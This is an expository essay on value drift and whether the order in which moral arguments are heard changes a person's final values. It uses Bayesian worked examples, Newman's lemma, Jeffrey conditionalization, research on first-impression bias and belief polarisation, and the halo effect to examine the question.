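# Value drift under self-modification and the stability of moral beliefs

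## Can accepting one moral argument change how the next is judged?

Value drift is a change over time in what an agent cares about that the agent did not intend or would not have approved of beforehand. The agent may be a person, an organisation or a computer program. Illness, new friends or a new job can cause drift. Moral reasoning can cause it too, which is awkward because most people think it good to change one's mind on hearing a sound moral argument. Someone who accepts an argument may not only adopt its conclusion but also weigh the next argument differently. Two people who hear the same arguments in a different order could then end up with different values, and each could believe that she had reasoned well at every step.

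Commenters on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, disagreed about whether people can be wrong about their own values. The discussion arose under *Against Cryonics & For Cost-Effective Charity*, a post of 10 August 2010 in which a member writing as multifoliaterose argued that people who pay for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) would do more good by giving the money to a cost-effective charity. One participant said that someone who dies to give a stranger a chance of survival has made an error of judgment. Others doubted that an outsider could know this. One of them pointed out that different cultures have contradictory moral customs and act on them, and asked what values are if they do not influence behaviour.

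The commenter who answered started from the idea that people act on some balance among their psychological drives, and that reflection and culture both affect this balance. To turn these drives into the kind of values that decision theory (the formal study of choice) works with, a person has to resolve every conflict between them. "I tentatively assume this process to be confluent", the commenter wrote, meaning that the order in which a person applies moral arguments has little effect on the result. On this view, culture is another collection of moral arguments. It can bias a person's moral beliefs, but the bias cancels out if moral reasoning is confluent.

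A sceptic replied that "unmodified humans" were unlikely to resolve their conflicts in this way. As the sceptic understood neurology, holding a strong belief involves some self-modification, and a person's prior state presumably influences its direction. Moral arguments would then change both the person's estimates of value and the criteria by which she judges later moral arguments. The sceptic thought this was the same sort of thing as the halo effect, in which an overall impression tends to influence judgments of separate qualities.

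The first commenter partly conceded the point, writing "Not humans themselves, sure," and agreed that environment undoubtedly causes some divergence between people. But the commenter argued that surface features such as explicit beliefs do not adequately reflect what that divergence is like. The commenter also considered the whole discussion mostly useless speculation that could at best inspire more formal work.

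The two ended closer than they began, since both accept that actual people do not reason confluently. They still differ over how much a person's stated beliefs reveal. Those beliefs may show what she would value once she had settled all her conflicts, or only which arguments she has heard so far. Neither side offered evidence, and the sceptic's inference skips a step. If accepting an argument changes the standard for judging later ones, the order of arguments could affect where a person ends up, but later arguments might also undo the change. The first commenter's inference needs further assumptions too. Cultural differences between two people would cancel out only if order has no effect on either of them, they start with much the same drives, and they eventually hear much the same arguments.

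### Values, moral beliefs and standards

*Premise one* (Ammann, 2023) defends the claim that human values are malleable. It gives the example of Anna, a meat-eater who changed her values about the moral standing of animals and became a vegetarian. Adding a few details to her story will help distinguish the things a moral argument can change.

Anna's *values* are what she cares about for its own sake and uses to rank outcomes. She now prefers that fewer hens suffer, even if she never meets them. Her *moral beliefs* are her judgments that something is right, wrong, good or bad, which she holds with varying confidence. She may be nearly certain that hurting an animal for fun is wrong but only fairly sure that eating eggs is. Values and moral beliefs usually go together, though plenty of people believe they ought to give more to charity and feel little desire to do so. Her *standard of judgment*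 is the rule or disposition she uses to decide how much a moral argument should influence her. Few people could state theirs, but it shows in what they count as relevant, whom they trust, and how much proof they want before they give up something they like.

Suppose Anna now hears the argument that she should stop buying eggs from farms that keep hens in crowded sheds, because the hens suffer there. The argument will persuade her more than it would have a year ago, because she now accepts its premise that a hen's suffering matters. That does not by itself show a change in her standard for judging arguments. If she had learned about the sheds first, she could have remembered the fact and drawn the same conclusion once somebody persuaded her about animals. The order affects only when she stops buying these eggs.

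Then a farmer tells her that hens on a good farm have pleasant lives, and that they would never have existed if nobody ate eggs. When she ate meat, she might have thought this a fair point and weighed it with the rest. After six months as a vegetarian, she may take it for an excuse and discount it because of who is speaking. Nothing in the argument that converted her implies that farmers argue badly. Her standard has changed, because she now demands more of one side than of the other. Had the farmer reached her first, she might have accepted his point and asked for stronger proof from the vegetarians. The dispute about order depends on whether she would later have corrected for that.

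Changes of factual belief can look like changes of value. Ammann imagines someone who likes chocolates and wants a yellow box because they think there are some inside. When they discover that the box is empty, they lose interest in it, but they still like chocolate. One rough test is to make the old belief true and see whether the old desire returns. If somebody refills the box, the person should want it again. Likewise, if Anna cared about hens all along and gave up eggs only because she learned how hens live, she would buy eggs from a farm with contented hens, but not if she has come to think that people should not use animals at all.

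A critic could treat every case like the yellow box. Ammann considers this objection using the example of Garry, who sets out to appreciate poetry and succeeds. The critic could say that Garry may not have gained a new value, only another way to get pleasure, which he valued from the start. Ammann replies that calling some values "fundamental" can mean two things. It may mean only that some values change less readily than others, as the wish not to go hungry changes less readily than a preference for certain foods. That is compatible with values changing. Or it may mean that fundamental values never change and all other values are only means to them, which is a much stronger claim and does conflict with Ammann's.

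Examples alone will not refute the stronger claim, because its defender can always suppose a deeper value that stayed fixed. Ammann's objection to a related theory, which holds that children already have their adult values in latent form, also applies here. A child who finds all violence atrocious might become a pacifist, or an adult who thinks the state must keep its monopoly on force because order prevents more violence than it inflicts. Saying that the adult view was latent in the child does not help predict which view it will be. Ammann adds that people start with an incomplete picture of the world, so they meet situations towards which they cannot already have an attitude, and they have to form one. This argument makes fixed values implausible, but it rests on common observation rather than measurement. A reader of the essay suggested settling the question by polling people at various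 ages. A poll would certainly find changed answers, but it would need something like the refilled box to show whether new values or new facts caused the change.

Ammann calls Anna's case replacement, meaning that a new value displaces an old one on the same issue. Values can also develop, as when Bob, who prizes courage, comes to prize compassion as well. A person can also refine a value she already has. Clara once took honesty to mean not knowingly saying false things, and now thinks it also rules out deceiving people with literal truths.

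Ammann sets a condition on all of these that bears directly on the LessWrong dispute. A genuine change of value must be one that could, "in the relevant sense", have gone another way. Clara could have refined her idea of honesty by asking whether white lies are acceptable, or how far one must go to avoid misleading people by accident. If her development had been inevitable, one could object that she was only working out a value she had held all along. But suppose that moral reflection is confluent, and that Clara will eventually hear every argument there is. She would then reach the same end point whatever path she took, so by Ammann's condition her values would not have changed, however much her opinions and conduct had. It seems better to drop the condition and count any change in what a person cares about for its own sake as a change of value. Otherwise, the definition alone rules out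 values changing along a fixed course.

An agent's standard for judging moral arguments can also change while its values stay the same. Suppose Anna becomes more willing to trust arguments that appeal to disgust, but her moral views don't change. She would still rank outcomes as she did before, and the difference would appear only when she next encountered such an argument. This kind of change is hard for even the agent itself to detect, because if it checks its values, it will find them all unchanged.

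### Self-modification in a wide sense

Self-modification, in the wide sense, is any change an agent makes to its own later values or standards, whether or not it means to. The sceptic's remark that strong belief involves self-modification is easier to understand in this sense. A machine rewriting its own code is the extreme case, but forming an ordinary habit also counts, as does acting on a conviction for years until it feels beyond question.

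Even very small acts may influence later decisions. *Cached Selves*, a LessWrong post about how people's past words and actions affect them later, recounts an experiment by Freedman and Fraser. Someone posing as a volunteer asked homeowners to put a big, ugly "Drive Safely" sign in their yard, and 19% agreed. In a similar group, a different volunteer first asked for a three-inch version of the sign, and nearly everyone agreed. When the original volunteer asked this group to take the big sign two weeks later, 76% agreed. The post suggests that they had begun to see themselves as people who care about safe driving. But the experiment measured whether homeowners agreed to a sign, and they might have agreed to be consistent or obliging, without caring any more about road safety than before. Still, if the post's explanation is even partly right, these people changed how they would respond to a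 later request without knowing it.

Other self-modification is deliberate. Ammann draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard, who describes aspiration as the pursuit of something whose value one can so far only glimpse. A person may work at appreciating haute cuisine before she can enjoy it, because she wants to become someone who does. She chooses the direction of the change but cannot yet fully see what is good about it. People who become parents, an example Ammann takes from Paul's work on transformative experience, may foresee even less of how they will change. A program that rewrites itself could in principle read its new code before running it, but it could do so without knowing how the new version would judge every argument it later met.

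Accepting an argument falls somewhere in the middle of this range. People do not decide to find an argument convincing, but the change comes about through their own thinking, so it counts as self-modification, unlike the effects of a head injury. Acting against one's values under threat does not count either because, as Ammann observes, a person at gunpoint behaves differently without having come to value anything new.

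### Four things that "stable" can mean

When people say that they want an agent's values to be stable, they may have any of four properties in mind.

The plainest kind of stability is that values stay *unchanged over time*. A man who holds the same values at seventy as at thirty has this kind of stability. He may owe it entirely to his surroundings, if he has lived among people who agree with him and one evening with a clever stranger would have converted him. In that case his values lack a second kind of stability, which is being *insensitive to small influences*. Values are stable in this sense if a slight difference in what an agent encounters, such as the wording of an argument or her mood when she hears it, makes at most a slight difference to the values she ends up with.

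The dispute on LessWrong is about *independence of order*, which means that a person reaches the same values whatever order she hears the arguments in. Her values can still change a great deal. If she gives each argument a fixed weight, whatever she has heard before, she could end up far from her original views, but she would reach the same views in any order. She can also be sensitive to small influences. Suppose she hears all the arguments about meat, adds up their weights and turns vegetarian if the total passes a threshold. The order doesn't matter, but if the total is close to the threshold, a slightly better speaker on one side can reverse her decision. Someone else could resist small influences and still depend on order. For example, a student might commit himself for life to whichever of two moral systems he studies first. No small influence will change his mind afterwards, but a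 different timetable would have led him to adopt the other system.

The last property is that the *earlier self would approve* of the later values. Callard's aspirant has it, if things go well, even though she changes her values on purpose. People with dementia often lose it. In *Remaining True to Ourselves*, Franklin-Hall (2024) asks whether caregivers should consider the former values of people whose illness has weakened their attachment to things that used to matter to them, or go by their current perspective. The question is hard partly because, as Franklin-Hall notes, we do not ordinarily consult what people used to care about when deciding what is best for them.

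Whether an earlier self would approve of a change is a separate question from whether the outcome depends on the order in which arguments are considered. A young woman who leaves home to travel may be glad to let chance encounters shape her, and may approve in advance, within limits, of whoever she becomes. Another person might reach the same conclusion whatever order she considered the arguments in, and that conclusion might have horrified her at the start. It also matters which earlier self approves. If Anna changes in ten small steps, the Anna of the day before each step may be content with that change. But the original Anna never had the chance to consider all ten together, and she might have refused.

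## When the order of arguments changes the conclusion

The two LessWrong commenters disagreed about a property that has an exact definition. An agent's *state* is everything about it that bears on its moral reasoning, including its values, moral beliefs, standard of judgment and memories. An argument then works like a function that maps the agent's state before hearing it to its state afterwards. If f is the effect of argument A and g is the effect of argument B, an agent that starts in state s ends in g(f(s)) when it hears A first and in f(g(s)) when it hears B first. The two arguments *commute* if these end states are the same for every s. If every pair of arguments on a list commutes, an agent that starts in a given state and hears the whole list ends in the same state whatever the order, because repeated swaps of neighbouring arguments can turn any order into any other.

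Suppose Anna is undecided about whether buying eggs is wrong. Her credence that it is wrong, meaning her degree of belief from 0 to 1, is 0.5. Arguments are easier to add up in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that a claim is true. A credence of 0.5 is 0 in log-odds, a credence of about 0.73 is +1, and a credence of about 0.27 is −1. Argument A, about the suffering of hens, is worth +1, and argument B, the farmer's reply, is worth −1. The table shows Anna's final belief under three rules for taking arguments into account.

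| Rule | A, then B | B, then A |
|---|---|---|
| Every argument has a fixed weight | 0 → +1 → 0 | 0 → −1 → 0 |
| Arguments against her current view count half | 0 → +1 → +0.5 | 0 → −1 → −0.5 |
| She halves her old log-odds before adding each argument | 0 → +1 → −0.5 | 0 → −1 → +0.5 |

With fixed weights, the order of the arguments makes no difference. If Anna gives less weight to arguments against her current opinion, she ends up favoring the side she hears first, with a credence of about 0.62 if the argument in favor came first and about 0.38 if the argument against did. If her old opinion fades, she ends up favoring the side she hears last.

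Hearing more arguments does not necessarily remove the effect of order. Suppose Anna hears ten equally strong arguments on each side, in alternation. If she discounts arguments against her current view, each pair moves her half a point towards the side that spoke first. She ends at +5 or −5, more than 99% sure that the first side is right. If instead her old opinion fades, her confidence in a given answer eventually swings between about 66% and 34%, and her conclusion depends on who spoke last.

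Under the fading rule, Anna is not biased towards what she already thinks, since B lowers her log-odds by one point whatever her opinion. The order matters only because earlier arguments fade. Forgetting can therefore produce order-dependence, as can a change in the criteria for judging arguments, which is the cause the sceptic on LessWrong identified.

### A changed reading with an unchanged result

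An earlier belief can completely change how someone interprets a later piece of evidence, even if they would have reached the same final conclusion had the evidence come in a different order.

Suppose Anna gives a probability of 0.5 to the hypothesis (H) that a certain farm treats its hens well. An inspector may praise the farm (E1), and so may a neighbour (E2). If H is true, the inspector will praise it with probability 0.8 and the neighbour with probability 0.4. If H is false, these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.3. The probability that both will praise it is 0.24 in either case. This could be because a bad farm mostly gets praise when the farmer asks for it, and he usually asks both people. The neighbour of a good farm seldom bothers to speak up once the inspector has done so.

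The neighbour's praise alone is evidence for H, since it has probability 0.4 if the farm is good and 0.3 if it is bad. It would raise Anna's credence from 0.5 to about 0.57. But suppose she has already heard the inspector's praise, which put her odds at two to one in favour of H. The probability that the neighbour also praises the farm is then 0.24/0.8 = 0.3 if the farm is good and 0.24/0.4 = 0.6 if it is bad, so the neighbour's praise counts two to one against H and brings her back to even odds. If she hears the neighbour first, her odds rise to four to three in favour of H. The inspector's praise then has probability 0.6 if the farm is good and 0.8 if it is bad, so it counts four to three against H and also brings her back to even odds.

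In a sense, the inspector had made Anna suspicious of praise by the time she listened to the neighbour. But her suspicion followed from probabilities that she held before she met either of them, and those probabilities do not depend on the order of the meetings. Showing that earlier beliefs influence later judgments is therefore not enough to refute confluence. The sceptic also has to show that accepting an argument permanently changes the underlying scheme by which a person weighs arguments.

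To reason this way, Anna has to remember why she believes what she does. If she remembered only that the odds were two to one in favour of H, and treated the neighbour's praise as independent evidence, her odds would rise to eight to three. She would get the same figure in the other order, but it would be wrong, because she would have counted the praise twice when it may have had a single cause.

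### Routes that part and meet again

Confluence is a weaker requirement than commuting. It allows two people who take up different arguments first to disagree for a while, so long as further reflection can lead them to agree. The term comes from the study of rewriting systems, which are sets of rules for replacing one expression with another. For example, in (3 + 4) × (2 + 5), one can work out either bracket first. The intermediate expressions differ, but the result is 49 either way.

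In 1942 the mathematician Max Newman proved that such a system is confluent if it meets two conditions, a result now known as Newman's lemma. The first condition is *termination*, meaning that no sequence of steps goes on for ever. The second is *local confluence*, meaning that whenever two different single steps lead from the same state to b and c, some state d is reachable from both b and c. A system that meets both conditions has exactly one end point for each starting point.

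The proof works backwards from the end points, which termination guarantees exist. Suppose that every state later than s has a single end point, and that two routes leave s through b and c. By local confluence, some state d can be reached from both b and c. The end point of d must then be the only end point of both b and c, so the two routes finish in the same place.

Local confluence alone does not guarantee that different orders of argument lead to the same conclusion. Imagine someone who wavers between two views about eating animals. While she leans towards vegetarianism, she can either switch to the other view or take a lifelong vow to eat no meat. While she leans the other way, she can switch back or buy a cattle farm and never reconsider. Local confluence holds because, whichever way she leans, she can still reach either commitment. But termination fails because she can waver indefinitely,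 and she may end up with either the vow or the farm.

The lemma applies to moral reflection only if two demanding conditions hold. Reflection must eventually end, without going back and forth between two views or meeting an endless supply of new considerations. And whenever it could go two ways, from any state a person could be in, the two branches must be able to rejoin. Discounting opposition fails the second condition if A and B are the only arguments and Anna hears each once, because she is then stuck at +0.5 or −0.5. It could meet the condition if she could also take a further step, such as setting her opinion aside and reweighing both arguments with fixed weights, which would bring her to 0 from either side.

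The lemma also requires the branches to meet exactly, whereas the commenter who hoped that moral reasoning is confluent claimed only that the result "depends little" on order. Small gaps left at each of a hundred forks could add up to a large one.

### What makes it the same argument?

Testing whether order matters requires presenting the same things in a different order, but a debate about uncertain evidence shows that it can be hard to say what "the same" means. In ordinary Bayesian conditioning, a person becomes certain of evidence E and changes her credence in a hypothesis H to her old credence in H given E. The order of such updates does not affect the result, as in the example of the inspector and the neighbour. But people often learn things without becoming certain of them. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for these cases. If an experience changes a person's credence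 in E to q, her new credence in H should be q times her old credence in H given E, plus (1 − q) times her old credence in H given that E is false.

Suppose Anna looks into a badly lit shed to see whether the hens are crowded. She thinks buying the eggs is 90% likely to be wrong if they are crowded and 20% likely if they are not. A first look raises her credence that the hens are crowded from 0.5 to 0.8, so by Jeffrey's rule her credence that buying the eggs is wrong becomes 0.76. A second look lowers her credence about the crowding to 0.3, and her moral credence falls to 0.41. If she takes the two inputs in the reverse order, 0.3 and then 0.8, she ends at 0.76, because her final moral credence depends only on the last input.

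Many philosophers think that the order in which evidence arrives should not affect what it is reasonable to believe. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, Kelly calls this the Commutativity of Evidence Principle and notes that several critics reject Jeffrey's rule for breaking it. In *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, Lange (2000) accepts the principle but defends the rule. As Cassell (2019) explains in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism*, Lange argues that reversing the order of the inputs does not reverse the order of the experiences behind them.

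Anna's second look took her from 0.8 to 0.3, so it must have been strong evidence against crowding. Her odds fell from four to one to three to seven, which means the look divided them by a little more than nine. Had it come first, it would have taken her from 0.5 to about 0.1, not 0.3. The other look, which multiplies her odds by four, would then have brought her up to 0.3. When the two looks are measured by how they change her odds, they lead to the same result in either order.

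Wagner (2021), in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's "Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability"*, reports a subtle error in Jeffrey's attempt to make successive updates commute using "relevance quotients", which compare a proposition's new probability with its old one. According to Wagner, Jeffrey found the remedy but never discussed it in print. Such ratios need care. For example, an observation that raises someone's credence from 0.5 to 0.8 multiplies it by 1.6, but it cannot do the same for someone already at 0.7, because no credence can be greater than 1.

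Cassell argues that Lange's answer fails as a general defence of Jeffrey's rule. If Lange is right, the rule takes a different kind of input from ordinary conditioning, and Cassell holds that this difference makes the inputs defective. The rule then fails either because its inputs do not commute or because they are the wrong kind.

The same question arises about moral arguments, since one can identify an argument by its words or by its effect on the listener. If Anna discounts opposition, a defender of confluence could say that the farmer gave her a weaker argument when he came second, since it moved her less. But that reply could explain away any failure to commute, and the claim that moral reflection is confluent would become empty. It seems better to hold the content of the argument fixed and let its effect vary. The order of arguments then matters if the same content, heard in a different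 order, leaves the listener with permanently different beliefs.

### First impressions that outlast the evidence

The rule that discounts opposition is a crude model of a bias that psychologists have studied for decades. *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) models it more carefully. In its example, a teacher wants to know whether Marta or Bart is smarter, and at first thinks either equally likely. He makes a series of observations, each of which points to the right answer with probability θ > ½. When he leans towards one pupil, he has probability q of misreading each observation that favours the other as support for his own view. He correctly reads observations that agree with him, and all observations while he is undecided. He does not know that he has this bias, and he updates by Bayes' rule on what he thinks he saw.

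The teacher is an ideal Bayesian if q is 0, and never changes his mind after the first observation if q is 1. For values in between, more evidence may or may not correct a mistaken belief. For example, say Bart is the smarter pupil, θ is 0.75, and the teacher misreads half of the conflicting observations, so q is 0.5. Once he leans towards Marta, a quarter of his observations will truly favour her, and he will misread half of the other three quarters, so 62.5% of what he sees will seem to confirm his mistake. His confidence in it will therefore tend to grow. In general, this happens when q is greater than 1 − 1/(2θ), which is one third in this example.

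The teacher's belief moves like a random walk, one step at a time towards Marta or Bart. From one step on Marta's side, the probability that he ever becomes undecided again is 0.375/0.625, or 0.6. From one step on Bart's side, where 87.5% of what he sees confirms his view, it is only 1 in 7. Rabin and Schrag use such probabilities to calculate a 7 in 52 chance, or about 13%, that he will become certain of the wrong answer even if he keeps observing for ever. With weaker observations, where θ is 0.6, the chance is 34%. With θ at 0.75, the same arithmetic gives a 48% chance of permanent error if the first observation points to Marta, but only 2% if it points to Bart.

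The teacher will on average be too confident of whatever he currently believes, but someone who knew his history could judge more precisely how sure he should be. If he has always favoured Marta, he has probably misread some evidence for Bart and should be less sure. If he favoured Bart for a long time and has only just switched to Marta, he has probably been misreading evidence for Marta all along and should be *more* sure. On this model, a recent convert may have better grounds for her new view than she realises.

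The teacher's opinion can also be evidence for the opposite view. Suppose θ is 0.75, q is 0.95, and he thinks he has seen four observations in Marta's favour and three in Bart's. He takes the odds to be three to one on Marta. An observer who knew these totals and his bias would put them at 0.63 to one, and so would bet on Bart. The teacher probably read the three observations for Bart correctly despite his bias, but he may have misread most of those he counted for Marta. Such a mixed record is rare when the bias is this strong, occurring little more than half a percent of the time. Across all cases, the teacher's best guess is still more likely to be right than wrong.

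The result most relevant to moral beliefs is that if the teacher starts out slightly on the wrong side and his observations are only a little better than chance, he will almost certainly never recover, however mild his bias. With a starting credence of 0.6 in the wrong answer, observations that are right 55% of the time, and a one-in-three chance of misreading an observation that conflicts with his belief, he has a 79% chance of never correcting his error. Teachers eventually see exam results, which could correct them, but it is much less clear what could correct someone who wonders whether it is wrong to bring a happy hen into existence in order to eat its eggs.

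In the model, the teacher never reconsiders an old observation. Real people sometimes do, when they change their minds and decide that the signs were there all along. A discussant of the paper suggested a version in which the teacher reinterprets all his past observations to favour whatever he now believes, and Rabin and Schrag expect this to make overconfidence worse. So looking back over old arguments will help Anna reach the same conclusion by both routes only if she can do it without letting her current view affect how she reads them.

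Rabin and Schrag draw on an experiment that Darley and Gross published in 1983. Seventy undergraduates judged the reading level of a nine-year-old girl. Some learned that her parents were graduates with white-collar jobs, and saw her playing in a well-to-do neighbourhood. The others learned that her parents were blue-collar workers who had finished only high school, and saw her playing in a poor one. Students given only this information put her reading at grade 4.29 on average in the first group and 3.90 in the second. Other students in each group also watched the same video of the girl answering questions with mixed success, and their estimates were further apart, at 4.67 and 3.71. Since the two groups were alike beforehand, the background information must have affected how the students interpreted the video. But nobody saw the video before learning about her family, so the experiment does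 not show whether the order made a difference.

There are signs that first impressions last outside the laboratory. Hirshleifer, Lourie and colleagues (2021), in *First Impression Bias*, found that stock analysts issued optimistic forecasts about a firm if it had done particularly well in the year before they began to follow it, and pessimistic forecasts if it had done particularly badly. Bad first impressions had a larger and longer-lasting effect. These impressions persisted even though analysts get regular corrections from company accounts. Agnew, Bateman and colleagues studied how people choose financial advisers, and found support for models in which people with limited memory use unclear signals to confirm what they already believe. Neither study concerns moral beliefs.

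### Is it reasonable to be harder on the other side?

Rabin and Schrag treat unequal handling of evidence as a mistake. Kelly, a philosopher at Princeton, thinks some of it may be reasonable. He starts from a 1979 study by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it read the same mixed set of studies on whether it deters murder. Afterwards, the supporters reported being more in favour of the death penalty, and the opponents reported being more against it. However, the students rated how far their own attitudes had moved, which is a weaker measure than comparing their views before and after. Henderson and Gebharter, in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, also note that later researchers criticised the study's method.

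Kelly calls one way of polarising like this Kripkean dogmatism, after a puzzle by the philosopher Saul Kripke. If I justifiably believe that the death penalty deters murder, it seems to follow that any evidence against this is misleading, and it seems sensible to ignore misleading evidence. Kelly follows Gilbert Harman in rejecting this reasoning. Once I have the contrary evidence, I may no longer be justified in my belief, and then I am no longer entitled to dismiss the evidence.

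The problem with the dogmatist is that his conclusions depend on the order in which he hears the evidence. Suppose two equally reliable authorities disagree, and he first consults the one whose office is nearer his home. He believes the first and dismisses the second, so his belief depends on where their offices are. Kelly raises the same objection to a milder view, which he finds in Lord, Ross and Lepper, that people may give less weight to studies that contradict a well-supported belief. Anna does this when she counts opposing arguments at half their weight, and her results of +0.5 and −0.5 show why Kelly objects, since the same arguments lead her to opposite conclusions when their order changes.

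But the people in these experiments seem to examine opposing evidence more closely rather than ignore it. Kelly illustrates the difference with Cebes, a character in Plato, who believes that humans have no immortal souls and hears Socrates argue that they do. In one version, Cebes reasons that since the conclusion is false, the argument must have a flaw somewhere, and he looks no further. In the other, his disbelief makes him examine the argument so closely that he finds a real equivocation he would otherwise have missed. In both versions, he would have accepted the argument if he had started out neutral. But in the second he has a good reason for resisting it, and that reason would be just as good coming from someone who believed in immortal souls.

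People's beliefs similarly affect whether they look for other explanations. When people who doubt that the death penalty deters murder hear that a state with the death penalty has a low murder rate, they will look for some other cause. Believers tend to take the figure as confirmation and stop there. Kelly argues that how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis depends on which rival explanations one knows of. A doubter who thinks of a plausible rival is therefore right to be less impressed by the figure than a believer who has not thought of it.

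The order of evidence affects what these people end up believing, but Kelly denies that this breaks the Commutativity of Evidence Principle. The people have the same evidence in a narrow sense, meaning the same data, but not in the broad sense, which includes the flaws and rival explanations they have noticed. People with the same broad evidence ought to believe the same thing, however they acquired it. Order matters because it affects what broad evidence a person ends up with. Kelly accepts that this is path dependence but doubts that it makes the resulting beliefs unreasonable.

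In terms of states and functions, Kelly includes more in the state, such as the flaws and rival explanations a person has found. People can tell each other about these, so two opponents who arrived at their views by different routes would have the same evidence in Kelly's sense if they exchanged everything they had noticed. Such an exchange would not help two dogmatists, because neither has looked for flaws or rival explanations to share.

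Kelly argues that someone who knows about polarisation also knows that her evidence is likely to favour what she already believed. She should therefore be less confident of beliefs that have had this advantage for a long time, such as those she picked up from her parents. Having better reasons now than she had as a child is no defence, since she may have found them only because she already held the belief. If she knows nothing of the bias, Kelly thinks her belief can be reasonable as it stands, though he admits to mixed feelings about this.

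*Affective polarization, evidence, and evidentialism* turns these mixed feelings into an objection to evidentialism, the view that justification depends only on the evidence a person has at the time. The chapter agrees that, on this view, biased ways of gathering evidence leave a belief justified. But most people feel that such biases do undermine a belief, and the chapter takes this as a reason to doubt that evidentialism is a complete account of justification. *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) holds that Kelly is committed to calling it rational to look harder at one side, and that he reaches this view by comparing the practice with dogmatism, which makes almost any practice look good. Kelly also argues that scientists reasonably spend more effort on results that their theory cannot explain than on results that it can. He is cautious about extending this argument to individuals,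 however, because the theories of a mature science may have earned a trust that one person's opinions have not.

Dorst's *Rational Polarization*, a later defence of polarisation, starts from the fact that some evidence is easier to recognise than other evidence. Dorst imagines Haley, who has seven seconds to decide whether some letters can be completed to make a word. They can if a coin landed heads, but not if it landed tails. Dorst argues that Haley can assess her evidence more easily when there is a word to find, so on average her credence in heads should rise a lot if the coin landed heads and fall only a little if it landed tails. Before seeing the letters, she could then expect to become more confident of heads without being irrational.

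*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* sides with the standard Bayesian reply, which begins from the most detailed question that Haley can always answer. Suppose this question is whether she has found a word, and that when there is a word, she finds it half the time. She then has a one-in-four chance of finding a word and becoming certain of heads. Three times in four she finds nothing, and her credence in heads should drop to one third. The average is exactly one half, so she cannot expect her credence to rise or fall.

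The same calculation applies when Anna searches the farmer's argument for a flaw. She should think less of the argument if she finds one, and more of it if she searches hard and finds nothing. As long as she counts both results, she has no reason to expect the extra scrutiny to move her opinion in a particular direction. But the scrutiny will tend to favour her existing view if she remembers the flaws she found in his arguments and forgets the searches that found none.

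## The halo effect and the spread of approval

The sceptic on LessWrong thought that a change in a person's criteria for judging moral arguments was the same sort of thing as the halo effect. Thorndike (1920), who named the effect, studied how US Army officers rated other men. The officers gave separate ratings for physique, intelligence, leadership, character and general value to the service. He found that the correlations between these ratings were "too high and too even".

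A correlation of 0 means that two ratings have no tendency to rise together, and a correlation of 1 means that they rise in perfect step. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, gives Thorndike's figures for one officer who rated 137 aviation cadets. The officer's ratings for intelligence had a correlation of 0.58 with his ratings for leadership, 0.64 with those for character and 0.51 with those for physique. It is hard to see why the more intelligent cadets should also have had much better physiques, even if they might be expected to lead better. Thorndike considered flying skill highly specialised, but its correlation with general ability as an officer averaged 0.67 across eight judges. He concluded that the raters could not treat a man as a compound of separate qualities and judge each by itself.

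### A warm lecturer and a cold one

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, pointed out that a correlation between two judgments cannot prove that one influences the other. Pleasant people may really be better looking on average. Or the personalities someone likes may happen to go with the looks they admire. For example, a football player may like hearty men and admire brawn, while a drama student likes wit and admires a lean look. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men lean, both students will rate the men they like as handsome, even if their liking has no effect on how they judge looks.

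Nisbett and Wilson changed how likeable a man was and kept everything else about him the same. They showed 118 students a seven-minute interview with a Belgian lecturer who spoke English with an accent. Half saw a version in which he was friendly and enthusiastic and said he enjoyed class discussion. The other half saw him answer the same questions coldly and say he gave weekly quizzes because he couldn't otherwise trust students to do the reading. On an eight-point scale of how much they would like him as a teacher, the students gave the warm lecturer 5.48 on average and the cold one 3.18.

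The students also rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent. Most of those who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. About half of the first group found his accent irritating, compared with a large majority of the second.

The lecturer might have smiled more when he was acting warm, so Nisbett and Wilson showed the interviews without sound to another 34 students. They rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both versions. The silent videos could not rule out a difference in his accent, so the accent result depends on whether he spoke the same way both times.

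Nisbett and Wilson then asked some of the students whether liking or disliking the lecturer had affected their ratings of his qualities. Most said it had not. When they asked others the reverse question, those who had seen the cold version tended to say that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. They may have been partly right if his accent really was unpleasant, but then the students who saw the warm version were wrong to think it had not affected them. Most students stuck to their denials in conversation afterwards. One woman insisted she had judged his looks before he began to talk.

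In a later experiment, reported in *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, students led to believe that a lecturer was warm judged him a more effective teacher than did those who believed he was cold. They also thought him more sociable and humane, but this is weaker evidence of a halo, since that is much of what people mean by "warm".

A 1974 experiment by Landy and Sigall comes closer to judging arguments. As Nisbett and Wilson describe it, male students gave an essay a substantially higher mark if they believed an attractive woman had written it than if they believed an unattractive woman had. The difference was especially large when the essay was poor. The students had the whole essay to read, so they did not need to guess its quality from anything else.

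### How approval could spread

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky treats the halo effect as one case of a wider tendency, the affect heuristic, in which a general feeling that something is good or bad influences other judgments about it. He notes in his post *The Halo Effect* that people who have heard about the benefits of nuclear power are likely to rate its risks as lower. A feeling can therefore spread from one claim to another, as well as from one quality of a person to another.

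Suppose a campaigner persuades Anna that the suffering of hens matters. She feels good about her new belief, and some of this feeling attaches to him. When he then says that eggs damage the heart, she is inclined to agree, although she knows nothing about hearts. She also begins to dislike a farmer who disagrees with the campaigner, and she becomes suspicious of the farmer's figures on how his hens live. Her belief now seems better supported than before, because a man she trusts holds it and a man she distrusts rejects it.

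The last step closes a loop. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Affective Death Spirals*, compares such loops to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. Whether approval keeps growing depends on how much new approval each unit produces. If each unit produces half a unit more, an initial unit leads to a half, then a quarter, and so on, and the total never exceeds two. If each unit produces more than one, approval keeps growing. Yudkowsky thinks that an ordinary halo dies out, but that an idea can pass this threshold if it feels good enough and seems to explain enough. His example is a communist who finds Marx confirmed by every missed promotion and every hamburger. According to LessWrong's wiki entry *Affective death spiral*, negative beliefs can feed on themselves in the same way.

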